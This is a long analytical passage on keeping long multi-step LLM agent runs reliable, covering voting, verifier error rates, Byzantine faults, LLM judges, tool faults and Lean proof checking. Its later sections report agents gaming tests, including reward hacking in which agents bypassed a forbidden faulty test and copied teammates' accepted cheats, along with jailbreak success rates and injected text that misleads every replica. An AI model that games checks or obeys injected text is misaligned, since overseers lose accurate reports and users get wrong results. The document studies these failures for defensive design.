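### The cost of requiring every check to pass

Zhao and colleagues also work out what imperfect checks cost over a long task. In the simplest version of their law, checks err independently and every output of the same kind is equally easy to judge. The system retries each step until an output passes all t checks. The odds that the accepted output is wrong are then

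q/(1 − q) = ε/(1 − ε) × (α/β)^t

and a task of n steps succeeds with probability (1 − q)^n.

In a hypothetical task of 1,000 steps, a model errs on 5% of steps, and a verifier accepts 95% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones. With one check per output, the task succeeds 0.4% of the time. With two checks it succeeds 56% of the time, with three 94%, and with four 99.4%. The checks reject few correct outputs, so even with four, each step takes only 1.3 attempts on average.

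A verifier that often rejects correct outputs greatly increases the number of attempts a long task needs. With Aksu's verifier and a model that is right 55% of the time, a million-step task needs 12 checks per output for a 95% chance of success. A correct output passes all 12 checks 7% of the time, so each step takes about 26 attempts. Zhao and colleagues prove that the number of attempts per step grows as a power of the task's length, whereas the number of votes needed per step grows with the logarithm of that length.

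Most of these model calls come from requiring every check to pass. A system could instead accept an output once acceptances lead rejections by 12, and discard it once rejections lead by 12. This gives the same reliability with about 38 model calls per step. Requiring 12 passes in a row takes 109, even if the system stops checking at the first rejection.

Another way to save money is to check less often. The system can verify its state every k steps and, if it finds an error, return to the last state that passed. With a perfect verifier that costs c times as much as a step, the expected cost of the task is

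(n/k) × (k + c) / (1 − ε)^k

A larger k means fewer checks but more wasted work after each error. Zhao and colleagues tested this with GPT-6 Astra on their chains of 16 calculations, where a check cost 87% as much as a step. Checking every four steps was the cheapest policy that met their reliability target. It failed on one chain in 100, and its average cost matched the forecast. But the task made checking unusually easy, because a program could combine four calculations into one for the verifier.

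### Resampling until the tests pass

Research on programming had already shown that a flawed verifier limits how much extra attempts help. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write short programs until one passed a benchmark's tests, then tested that program more thoroughly. Even with unlimited attempts, some of the weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model at the time. Extra attempts raise the chance that some program will pass without making a passing program more likely to be correct.

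Further attempts can even make results worse, because the problems that need many attempts tend to be the hard ones. Suppose the tests accept all correct programs and 5% of wrong ones. On an easy problem that the model solves 90% of the time, a program that passes is right 99.4% of the time. On a hard problem that it solves 1% of the time, a program that passes is right only 17% of the time. As the remaining problems get harder, a larger share of the programs accepted in each round are therefore wrong.

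When Stroebl and colleagues counted a wrong program as a loss, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even if attempts were free, and for some weak models it was zero. The models are now old, but the arithmetic applies to any model and any verifier that sometimes accepts wrong outputs. Most of the effect came from tasks with weak tests. If a gap in a test suite lets a mistake through, every rerun of the same tests will share that false acceptance.

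### Missing answers and wrong answers

*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* uses coding theory to analyse agents that check each other. It models a task as a large set of true-or-false statements, such as the claim that one step of a proof is valid. Some agents judge single statements, and others check whether a small group of statements are all true. Any agent may fail to answer, and messages between agents may get lost.

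The checks can often settle steps for which agents give no answer. In a version of the paper's example, four steps prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, but step 3 contains a mistake. Agents have confirmed steps 1 and 2, but those responsible for steps 3 and 4 give no answer. If a check finds that steps 1, 2 and 4 are all valid, step 4 is confirmed. If another check finds that steps 1, 2 and 3 are not all valid, the mistake must be in step 3. A passed check confirms every statement it covers, but a failed check identifies the wrong statement only if all the others it covers are already known to be valid.

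The paper extends density evolution, a method that tracks the share of missing values from one round of messages to the next. Engineers use it for low-density parity-check codes, in which each parity rule covers only a few bits. In a standard design, each bit belongs to three rules and each rule covers six bits. If fewer than about 42.9% of the bits are missing, decoding recovers almost all of a long block. If 45% are missing, about 32% of the bits stay missing however many rounds follow. The paper proves that networks of agents have a similar threshold, which depends separately on how often agents give no answer, how often checks give no answer, and how often messages get lost.

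These results assume that every answer an agent gives is correct. The paper explicitly leaves out confident wrong answers and correlated failures. In the example, suppose the agent for step 3 wrongly called it valid and the agent for step 2 gave no answer. The failed check would then be attributed to step 2. Wrong answers are also harder to repair than missing ones. A bit stored in three copies can be recovered after any two are lost, but if two copies flip, a majority vote returns the wrong value.

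The model fits a proof checker that sometimes runs out of time. It is a much worse fit for a language model that judges other models' work, because such a judge usually gives an answer, right or wrong.

### Language models as judges of long runs

Rahman and colleagues tested six models as judges on TRAVERSE, their benchmark of annotated agent runs. Each model read a run and had to find the first mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best in software engineering, finding it in 26.8% of runs, and GPT-5.5 did best in computer use, with 32.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 found it in only 7.2% of the software engineering runs. Many guesses were close, and GPT-5.5 came within three steps about half the time. Human annotators also sometimes disagreed on the exact step.

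A verifier only has to decide whether a run contains a mistake, which is easier than finding it. The published results imply these acceptance rates:

| Judge | Type of run | Accepts correct runs | Accepts runs with a mistake | β/α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Software engineering | 45% | 18% | 2.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software engineering | 83% | 68% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | Computer use | 20% | 2% | 9.0 |
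| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use | 49% | 8% | 6.3 |

All four ratios are above Aksu's threshold of 1, but the software engineering ratios are low. If an agent gets 75% of software engineering runs right, one check by GPT-5.5 raises the share of correct runs among those accepted to 88%, but also rejects more than half of the correct runs. A check by Claude Opus 4.6 raises the share to only 78%. Newer models may be better judges. The test also used single verdicts, so it doesn't show how much repeated verdicts would help.

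Training can produce a better judge. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a four-billion-parameter model, on runs in which every step was marked correct or incorrect. Most of these steps are correct, so a model could score well by approving everything. To prevent this, they set the step-accuracy reward for a failed run to the share of correct steps Scout approved times the share of wrong steps it caught, so approving every step earned nothing. Scout located the first mistake in a run more accurately than the much larger models.

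Scout also improved results when it chose among several finished runs of the same task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 computer-use tasks, Scout's choices succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt by the best agent and 84.3% when Gemini 3.1 Pro chose. On SWE-bench Verified the gain was small, from 76.8% for the best single agent to 78.0%, perhaps because Scout was trained mostly on terminal tasks. On biological data analysis, which was not in its training data, it raised success from 50.1% to 53.2%. The training labels gave Scout information that the other judges lacked, so its advantage fits Aksu's argument that better checking needs new evidence.

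### Faults that give no signal

Agents also have to judge the results their tools return. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, tested how well they do this by introducing one fault into each of many multi-step tasks, such as booking travel or managing files. Some faults produced an error message, for example when a tool timed out or was missing. Others made the tool return a plausible but wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60% or a list missing an item.

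The six models reported a problem in 91.3% of cases with an explicit error, 58.8% of cases with a plausible wrong value, and 26.8% of cases where the tool had worked correctly. As verifiers, they therefore accepted correct results only 1.8 times as often as plausible wrong ones (73% versus 41%), but 8.4 times as often as explicit errors. The detection rate was almost identical for three different kinds of explicit error, which suggests that the models were responding more to the error message than to the content.

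Kraishan found that telling agents to check whether each result was what they expected made no measurable difference, but tested this on only one pair of Claude models. Models with reasoning turned on noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than closely related models without it, but were more likely to change their next action.

The measure of noticing is limited to what agents wrote, so an agent that noticed a problem without mentioning it counted as having missed it. The wrong values also seldom changed the final state of the task. They mattered more for what agents told the user, where a wrong figure could pass for a correct one.

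This helps explain why test feedback is so useful to software agents. A failing test turns a hidden mistake into an explicit error, which agents usually notice, but tests only do this for the mistakes they cover.

### Where a mechanical checker exists

Shared errors stop being a problem if the verifier never accepts a wrong output (α = 0), however unreliable the model is. Zhao and colleagues prove that completing n steps takes n/(1 − ε) attempts on average if each step is retried until a perfect verifier accepts it. A model that is right 1% of the time needs about 100 attempts per step, but every step it completes is correct. Voting would fail if the model usually gave the same wrong answer.

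Proof checkers come close to this ideal. Lean tests every inference in a proof against fixed logical rules, which, like a parity check, requires no understanding of the argument. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof with the company's model Claude. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

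Suppose each line of an unchecked proof of this length had an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. The proof would contain about 17 wrong lines on average, and the chance that it contained none would be one in 24 million. With Lean, the model's error rate affects how long it takes to find a proof, but not whether an accepted proof is valid. Aksu adds that a proof checker is hard to game. A system that tries millions of outputs may eventually find one that a language model wrongly accepts, but Lean applies the same rules no matter how the proof was found.

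Proofs checked in Lean are the best evidence that unreliable generation can produce long, reliable results. This method requires a formal statement of the goal, but not independent errors, a low error rate or matching outputs. Lean can't check whether the formal statement expresses what people meant. That risk is small for the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement takes only a few lines and many mathematicians can read it. It is larger for a big program, whose specification may be long and contain mistakes.

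Lean also accepts a proof's axioms without proof. An author can add new ones, so reviewers need to check which axioms the proof uses. The checking program and the computer that runs it could also be faulty, although separate checking programs make it unlikely that such a fault would go unnoticed. A proof checker can only reject bad proofs, so more attempts will not produce a result if the statement is false or the model never finds a valid proof.

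Much of what agents do has no formal statement. Lean could verify that the shop owner's function removes every record with a repeated email address, but not that the addresses in the database are current or that the owner would be happy with the new mailing list.

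## Random, Byzantine and adversarial faults

Lean rejects an invalid proof whether the mistake is accidental or meant to deceive. Voting offers no such protection, because an opponent may be able to make several replicas fail together. The number of replicas a system needs therefore depends on what a faulty replica might do.

### From crashes to Byzantine faults

The mildest fault is a crash, in which a replica gives no output, as when a model call times out. If the system detects the missing output and the other replicas answer correctly, f + 1 replicas can tolerate f crashes, because at least one will still answer.

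A random wrong value is harder to handle because it looks like any other answer, so the system has to compare the replicas' answers. With 2f + 1 replicas and at most f wrong answers, at least f + 1 answers are correct and win the vote, even if all the wrong ones match. If the wrong answers all differ, fewer replicas are enough, because two matching correct answers beat any number of wrong ones.

Replicas return correlated wrong values when a single cause, such as the order of the list at MAKER's step 10,241, affects several of them. A vote among 2f + 1 replicas still works, but f must be at least the number of replicas that the cause could affect.

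A replica with a Byzantine fault may behave in any way, including sending different answers to different recipients or coordinating with other faulty replicas. A trusted vote among 2f + 1 replicas can still mask f of these faults. The program that counts the votes takes one answer from each replica, so conflicting messages have no effect.

### Why agreement without a trusted vote takes more replicas

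Some systems have no trusted program to count votes, so the agents must agree by exchanging messages. Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved in 1980 that agreement despite f faulty participants requires at least 3f + 1 participants in total if messages carry no signatures. They named the problem in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982).

The smallest case has one coordinator and two workers, any one of which may be faulty. The coordinator tells both workers either to delete a file or to keep it. Worker A receives the order "delete", but worker B reports receiving "keep". Either B's report is false or the coordinator sent different orders, and A can't tell which. Because B might be faulty, A should obey the coordinator and delete the file. By the same reasoning, B should keep it. But if the coordinator is faulty, both workers are sound, yet one deletes the file and the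 other keeps it.

A third worker solves the problem. Each worker tells the others what order it received, and all of them follow the majority of the three reports. If one worker is faulty, each of the other two has two true reports and at most one false one. If the coordinator is faulty, all three workers have the same reports, so they reach the same decision. The general result follows from replacing each participant with a group of f.

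Signatures remove the ambiguity, because B can't produce a signed order that the coordinator never sent. But a signature shows who sent a value, not whether the value is right, so a vote on the answer still requires a majority of sound replicas. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) describes a system whose agents sign their messages, and it assumes an honest majority both among the agents that write answers and among those that score them.

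### The limit on how many replicas fail

Both bounds assume that at most f replicas fail. This is plausible for computers in different buildings with separate power supplies, but replicas of one model have no such separation. A majority vote among thirteen replicas tolerates up to six wrong answers. If each replica is wrong 5% of the time, independently, more than six are wrong about once in a million steps. But if something misleads every replica on one step in 200, the limit is exceeded on all of those steps, however many replicas there are.

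Patel and colleagues classify wrong model outputs as crash faults, because models don't actively try to defeat the vote, and conclude that their Six Sigma Agent needs 2f + 1 replicas rather than 3f + 1. The number is right, but it doesn't depend on that classification. Ordinary software collects and counts the answers, so 2f + 1 replicas would be enough even if the faulty ones were Byzantine.

They take the figure of 2f + 1 from Paxos and Raft, two protocols that keep copies of a database consistent when computers crash. Both require a majority for each decision, so that any two deciding groups share a member that can pass on earlier decisions. The protocols accept every message as true and would not correct a wrong value.

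Replication protects much better against crashes than against wrong answers. Suppose five replicas each fail independently 5% of the time. If every failure were a visible crash, the step would fail only when all five crashed, about 0.3 times in a million. If the failures are wrong answers, a majority vote fails about 1,160 times in a million, which is the 0.116% that Patel and colleagues calculate. Their calculation already treats failures as wrong answers, so the label doesn't distort their error rate.

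They give up any protection against errors that have a common cause or that someone has planned. Planned errors matter when processing invoices, routing customer support requests and analysing contracts, the uses they describe, because people outside the company write many of these documents and every replica reads the same document.

Researchers don't agree on how to classify an ordinary model mistake. Jo counts an agent that makes one as honest, and assumes that honest agents' answers are never far worse than a known distribution would predict. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, count the mistake as a Byzantine fault, because the agents that receive the answer can't distinguish it from sabotage. Their choice is the safest, but it makes the limit on faulty agents much harder to meet.

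### Can language-model agents reach agreement?

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested groups of agents on a simple problem. Each agent started with a random number from 0 to 50, and the group had to agree on one of these numbers. In every round, each agent sent all the others a proposal with a short justification, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. No agent had any reason to prefer one number to another.

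Without any Byzantine agents, the groups reached a valid agreement in 41.6% of 600 runs. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded 46.6% of the time and groups of 16 succeeded 33.3% of the time. An ordinary program would solve this version in one round, for example by having every agent adopt the lowest number proposed.

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four Byzantine agents, instructed to prevent agreement, to eight honest ones running Qwen3-14B. Even one Byzantine agent sharply reduced the success rate. The groups rarely settled on an invalid number and usually ran out of time instead.

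A single Byzantine agent could not have blocked the vote, because stopping needed only six of the nine votes and eight agents were honest. At least three honest agents must therefore have failed to vote for stopping in each round of a stalled game. The Byzantine agents also had to send the same message to everyone, and 3f + 1 participants are necessary only when faulty agents can send different messages to different participants. The failures are therefore better evidence about how these small models follow a protocol than about the classical bound. Larger models may well do better, but a short program can count the votes, so there is little reason to have any model do it.

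### Filtering out unreliable neighbours

Lee and colleagues designed a protocol for agents that communicate directly with their neighbours in a network. Each agent answers a question, scores its neighbours' answers, and discards up to F of the lowest-scoring ones, as long as they score below its own. It then revises its answer using the rest. The agents repeat this for six rounds.

The method depends on several conditions:

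- The question has one correct answer.
- No reliable agent has more than F unreliable neighbours, including honest agents that make mistakes.
- The network is well connected. For any two separate groups of agents, at least one group must have a member with F + 1 or more neighbours outside it.
- Agents can recognise correct answers and make use of them.

Under the second and third conditions, Lee and colleagues prove that filtering never splits the network into isolated parts. They also prove that every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. This second guarantee doesn't ensure that the kept answers are correct. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an agent confident in a wrong answer may give correct answers low scores and discard them. The last condition is the weakest because the same model writes and judges the answers.

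They compared the protocol with an earlier method that relies on the confidence each agent reports in its own answer, which a dishonest agent can misstate. In one test, four honest agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and three adversarial agents worked on problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition. The honest agents' accuracy began at 100% and, after six rounds, had fallen to 10% with the earlier method and to 93% with the protocol.

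This is a great improvement, but a trusted program that counted the seven agents' first answers would have been right every time, by four votes to three. It would also have needed only 7 model calls, compared with the protocol's 91. The protocol's advantage is that it needs no trusted central program.

When agents run weaker models, ordinary mistakes can push the number of unreliable agents past the limit F. One test on easier mathematics problems set F = 3 and used four agents running GPT-4o mini, two running the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, and one adversary. The stronger model was initially wrong on about a fifth of the problems, and the weaker one on about three quarters. If those errors were independent, more than three of the seven agents, including the adversary, would be unreliable on about 40% of the problems. The stronger agents finished about as accurate as they started, so the protocol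 limited the adversary's effect but didn't correct many of the honest agents' mistakes.

All the tests used seven or nine agents, one kind of adversarial behaviour, and questions that agents could answer in a single reply.

### Faults that last

How long a fault lasts also affects how much redundancy helps. Transient faults disappear on their own, intermittent ones come and go, and permanent ones remain until someone repairs them. If a tool fails on a random 10% of calls, three attempts will all fail only about once in a thousand times. If the tool is permanently broken, every attempt fails, and so does every replica that uses it.

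Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, studied these faults in tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. They collected 57,240 discussions of problems and code changes from 1,774 public projects, and had a language model classify the failures. Of the 13,824 failures they used, 91.3% were permanent, 8.0% intermittent and 0.75% transient. The permanent share is probably too high, because people are more likely to report a problem they can reproduce.

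They then put a program between agents and their tools to introduce faults in the same proportions. Two open models, with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters, attempted 25 tasks using three agent frameworks. The average task-completion score fell from 8.08 out of 10 to 3.23. Most runs still finished, but with much worse answers. The larger model did not keep a greater share of its normal score than the smaller one, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a modest difference.

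About four fifths of the faults in this mixture were error messages, delays or calls that never returned. The agents could notice these more easily than a wrong value, but noticing doesn't help much if no other tool can provide the information. After a failure, one framework usually tried another tool, while the other two more often stopped using tools and wrote an answer. An agent that fills in the missing information from memory may replace a visible crash with a wrong value, which later steps can no longer recognise as a fault.

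The experiment can't show how well retrying works, because only 9 of the 1,905 faults that occurred were transient or intermittent.

### Malicious text that every replica reads

An agent that reads emails or web pages may encounter text that someone wrote to mislead it. The agent and the software around it are sound, but if all replicas read the same text, it can mislead all of them. Voting then confirms the result the writer wanted, so the writer has in effect created a hard step.

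Average error rates are a poor guide to adversarial faults, because an opponent can keep trying and reuse whatever works. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports on a November 2026 competition in which 4,508 people tried to make models break their rules. They succeeded in 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

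Even at a 0.3% success rate, an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding within about 230 attempts if the attempts are independent. They probably are not, because participants averaged about 1,260 attempts each, yet only 1,179 participants ever succeeded. Success seems to depend heavily on the person's skill and persistence. Participants sent their messages directly to a model, so the rates may differ for text hidden in a document.

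Using different models helps only if the same text doesn't mislead most of them. Limits that ordinary software enforces are more dependable. If the shop's mailing list program requires the owner's approval for every deletion, the replicas can't delete a record on their own, however they interpret a customer's email.

### Work aimed at the check

An agent may also produce work that passes a check without doing the task, even without an adversary. Efroni (2026) calls this by its usual name, reward hacking, and notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that neither people nor language models detect it reliably. For the same reason, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats the cheating rates from its own automated monitor as lower bounds.

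Gray Swan measured how often agents cheated in 25 ordinary scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reporting on the results in *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), gives 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

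Some wrong outputs pass a verifier because the agent fitted them to the check, rather than by chance. Like other false acceptances that repeated checks share, they pass every recheck, and resampling until something passes can increase their proportion among accepted results. If a faulty test rejects every legitimate solution, all the results it accepts exploit the test.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied that extreme case in experiments with 20,111 agents. Each programming problem included a faulty test that correct code could not pass, and the instructions forbade agents from bypassing it. Agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. When a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had passed the tests, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when it showed only honest work.

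Rejected cheats still influenced other agents. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them in the record went on to cheat. A warning from an honest agent usually reduced cheating, but was much less effective once the cheat was marked as accepted in the record.

Agents can learn to cheat from earlier agents' results, which has no equivalent in gates. If three agents each cheat 7% of the time independently, a majority cheats in 1.4% of cases. If they work in turn and can see earlier results, the rates from Vaid's experiments imply that a majority cheats in about 10% of cases. Replicas that can't see each other's work, like MAKER's, avoid this problem.

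The tendency also varies greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The high rates for other models come from tasks with a broken test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the rates do not measure how often cheating starts or spreads in ordinary work.

### Matching the fault model to the error

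No single fault model fits all the ways in which agents go wrong.

| Source of error | Closest fault model | What can contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout or badly formatted reply | Crash | Another attempt |
| Slip that changes between samples | Random wrong value | A trusted vote |
| Shared misreading or permanently broken tool | Correlated fault | A different method, tool or source of information |
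| Malicious text that all replicas read | Correlated fault chosen by an opponent | Limits enforced by ordinary software |
| Work aimed at the check | Correlated fault that the check cannot detect | A better check, and replicas that work separately |
| Agent under someone else's control | Byzantine | 3f + 1 participants, or signatures and an honest majority |

Designing for Byzantine faults everywhere uses more replicas than necessary when errors are merely random. With 13 replicas, a trusted vote tolerates six wrong answers, while a Byzantine agreement protocol without signatures tolerates four faulty participants. If each replica is wrong 5% of the time, independently, more than six are wrong about once in a million steps, and more than four are wrong about 287 times in a million. The Byzantine protocol needs 28 replicas to reduce its failure rate to one in a million.

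The extra replicas also don't protect against causes that affect all of them. If an input might make one copy of a model behave arbitrarily, it might do the same to the other copies, so the only safe value for f, the assumed maximum number of faulty replicas, is the total number of replicas.

Suspicion can also do harm when no agent is faulty. In runs without Byzantine agents, Berdoz and colleagues warned some groups in the prompt that such agents might be present. Qwen3-14B reached valid agreement 59.1% of the time with the warning and 75.4% without it.

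## What follows for claims of arbitrarily long error-free runs

Voting works best when nobody attacks the agents, their tools work, and a trusted program counts the votes. MAKER ran under these conditions, and Meyerson and colleagues conclude that it can in principle scale far beyond a million steps.

### The argument for unlimited length

The argument has three premises:

1. Someone can divide the task into small steps, each of which has a correct output and needs only a short description of the current state.
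2. At every step, the correct output is more likely than any wrong one, by at least a fixed margin.
3. The votes on a step are independent, and whatever counts or checks them is reliable.

If these assumptions hold, the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks require more computation, but there is no maximum length.

The reasoning is valid, so anyone who disputes the conclusion has to dispute a premise. The table lists the premises alongside the kinds of agent error that violate them.

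| Premise | Errors that break it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steps have correct outputs and need little context | Ambiguous requests, unclear briefs, summaries that omit something | Replicas can agree on something the user did not want |
| The correct output leads at every step | Hard steps, malicious text, error rates that rise with task length | More votes make the wrong output more certain |
| The margin is fixed | Steps that are close to a tie | The number of votes grows much faster than the logarithm |
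| Votes are independent | Replicas that see each other's work | Extra votes add little |
| Counting and checking are reliable | Correct outputs that don't match, mistakes that every check misses | Wrong outputs win the vote or pass every check |

If the model chooses the correct output on a step 55% of the time and a single wrong one 45% of the time, the vote needs a lead of 15 votes to be right 95% of the time. If the split is 50.5% to 49.5%, it needs a lead of 148, which takes about 13,000 samples on average. A longer task has more steps that could be nearly tied, so the number of samples per step grows logarithmically with the task's length only if something about the task keeps every step a fixed margin away from a tie.

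### How hard steps limit length

Hard steps set a stricter limit, because no number of votes can overcome them. Suppose each step has an independent chance c of being hard. With enough votes, the system gets all the other steps right and all the hard ones wrong, so a run of n steps is error-free only if none of them is hard. The probability of that is

(1 − c)^n

The table shows how long a task can be before this limit falls to 95% and to 50%.

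| Share of steps that are hard | 95% chance of no errors | 50% chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5 steps | 69 steps |
| 1 in 1,000 | 51 steps | 693 steps |
| 1 in 10,000 | 513 steps | 6,931 steps |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 51,000 steps | 693,000 steps |

For a 95% chance of completing a million steps, no more than about one step in 20 million can be hard.

Taking fewer votes raises the limit because the correct output sometimes wins on a hard step by chance. But the leading wrong output is at least as likely to win, so the correct one wins no more than half the time. Even with no errors on other steps, the chance of an error-free run is at most (1 − c/2)^n. With one hard step in 10,000, this raises the run length with even odds of no errors from about 6,900 steps to at most about 13,900.

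In von Neumann's circuits, the last gate sets a minimum error rate that redundancy cannot remove, but this minimum applies only once, when someone reads the result. In an agent's run, each hard step has its own minimum error rate, so the probability of an error-free run falls with every hard step.

Nobody has measured c for ordinary agent work, but it varies between tasks. In Checkers Jumping with 13 checkers a side, two hard steps among the 195 would make c about 1%, while MAKER completed over a million Towers of Hanoi moves, all of them correct.

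The formula also assumes that hard steps are scattered at random. If they cluster in certain tasks, more tasks contain none. Suppose tasks have 10,000 steps and one step in 10,000 is hard. If the hard steps are scattered, 37% of tasks contain none. If they come in groups of ten, each within a single task, 90% of tasks contain none. GPT-5.2's uneven results in Checkers Jumping look more like clustering. For a developer with one particular task, more votes will lead to near-certain success or near-certain failure, and the developer may not know which.

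### When the limit does not apply

A step that is hard for one model may be easy for another model or method. Suppose that one step in 10,000 is hard for each of three models, and that the system takes many votes from each model and then the majority of the three results. If the models' hard steps are unrelated, at least two models fail together on about three steps in 100 million, and the even-odds length rises to about 23 million steps. If a tenth of each model's hard steps are hard for all three, the even-odds length is only about 69,000 steps. The limit still exists, but c now includes only the steps on which the combined system fails.

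A reliable checker such as Lean can remove the limit, provided that the model occasionally produces the correct output.

A long task may also consist of a few types of step repeated many times. If a billion steps belong to only 50 types, there are 50 chances of a hard step instead of a billion. If c is one in 10,000, the task has a 99.5% chance of containing no hard type. A developer can sample each type a few hundred times beforehand to find any on which the most common answer is wrong.

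Repetition helps only if steps of the same type are equally easy for the model. MAKER's strategy has only two rules, yet step 10,241 took far more votes than any of the 524,286 other moves that follow the same rule. If the prompts are identical, the system can store the correct answer the first time and stop asking the model. Repetition therefore helps most when the details change from step to step but the difficulty stays the same.

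### What a perfect run proves

MAKER's run had no errors in 1,048,575 steps. If each committed step had a 2.9 in a million chance of being wrong, a run of that length would be error-free only 5% of the time. The run therefore rules out any higher failure rate with 95% confidence, assuming that failures are independent and equally likely at every step.

At an error rate of 2.9 per million steps, the chance of an error-free run falls to 95% after about 18,000 steps and to 50% after about 240,000. One success alone therefore does not establish that MAKER could reliably repeat it. To show with 95% confidence that it succeeds at least 95% of the time, someone would need 59 perfect runs in a row, which would cost about $200,000 at the original estimate of $3,500 each. Even that result would apply only to this puzzle, since every run goes through the same positions.

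Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, approach the problem with Bayesian statistics. They consider an observer who starts with no information about a system's failure rate and then watches it work for a period t₀ without failing. The probability that it will work for a further period t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

An error-free run therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again, which for MAKER means another 1,048,575 steps. The chance of lasting about ten million more steps is 9%, and the chance is at least 95% only for the next 55,000. These figures are more favourable than the 240,000 and 18,000 above because they average over possible failure rates instead of using the highest rate that is plausible given the run.

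The recorded votes contain more information than the final result. With a vote error rate of 0.22% and a required lead of three votes, MAKER's formula predicts one wrong step in about 93 million, so a run of about 65 million steps would have an even chance of being error-free. This is roughly 270 times as long as the perfect run alone supports. The extra length depends on assuming that errors are independent and equally common at every step.

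The same votes cast doubt on that assumption, as step 10,241 shows. Suppose each million steps contains, on average, one step on which the model gives the right answer 55% of the time and a single wrong answer 45% of the time. With a lead of three, the vote fails on 35% of these steps. These steps alone reduce the even-odds length from 65 million steps to about two million. Vote margins can support claims of much longer error-free runs than error counts can, but a few unusual steps can undo most of the gain.

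### The same problem in flight software

Engineers faced this problem in the early 1990s, when aircraft began to depend on complex software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, testing one copy of the system would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce a failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

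One proposed solution was N-version programming, with a vote among three separately written programs. Suppose each version fails once in a million executions and the programs run once a second. If the versions fail independently, the vote fails about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, Butler and Finelli calculate that the chance of failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. The formula directly includes the rate at which two versions fail together, so someone has to measure that rate, which is so low that measuring it takes as long as testing the whole system.

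Butler and Finelli also show how testing can mislead. In their example, the versions would fail together about once in ten billion hours if they were independent, but they actually do so once in ten million. A test lasting 100 years would probably find no joint failures, so the engineers might conclude that the versions were independent and overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can refute an assumption about joint failures but cannot confirm it at such low rates. Meyerson and colleagues' preliminary test for double errors had the same weakness.

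Agents have an advantage over aircraft because developers can test many agent steps in parallel, as long as they can supply the correct state for each one. Butler and Finelli similarly found that testing becomes feasible for a system that receives inputs rarely but can process them quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each takes a tenth of a second to test, testing would take about 16 days instead of a million years. Ashmore (2014) also argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

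Making a task ten times as long only slightly increases the number of votes needed per step, but demonstrating the same reliability by testing takes ten times as many error-free steps. For the 64-disk Towers of Hanoi, MAKER's formula gives a required lead of only eight votes. Demonstrating a 95% success rate by testing would take 59 perfect runs of 1.8 × 10^19 moves each. A system might therefore be this reliable without anyone being able to confirm it by experiment.

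Testing also requires a trustworthy way to recognise errors. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that cheap computing has made very extensive simulated tests possible since their original paper, so doubt has shifted to whether the tests judge the results correctly. For the Towers of Hanoi, a short program can determine the right move. For a software project or a piece of research, the judge's error rate may be higher than the error rate the developer is trying to measure.

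### Evidence that there are no hard steps

A developer could look for hard steps and repair each one, for example by rewording the prompt. This helps most at the beginning, because the most common faults tend to appear first and the rarer ones that remain take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate these diminishing returns with data from a command and control system. By the 40th failure, total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and by the 130th it was 70 times.

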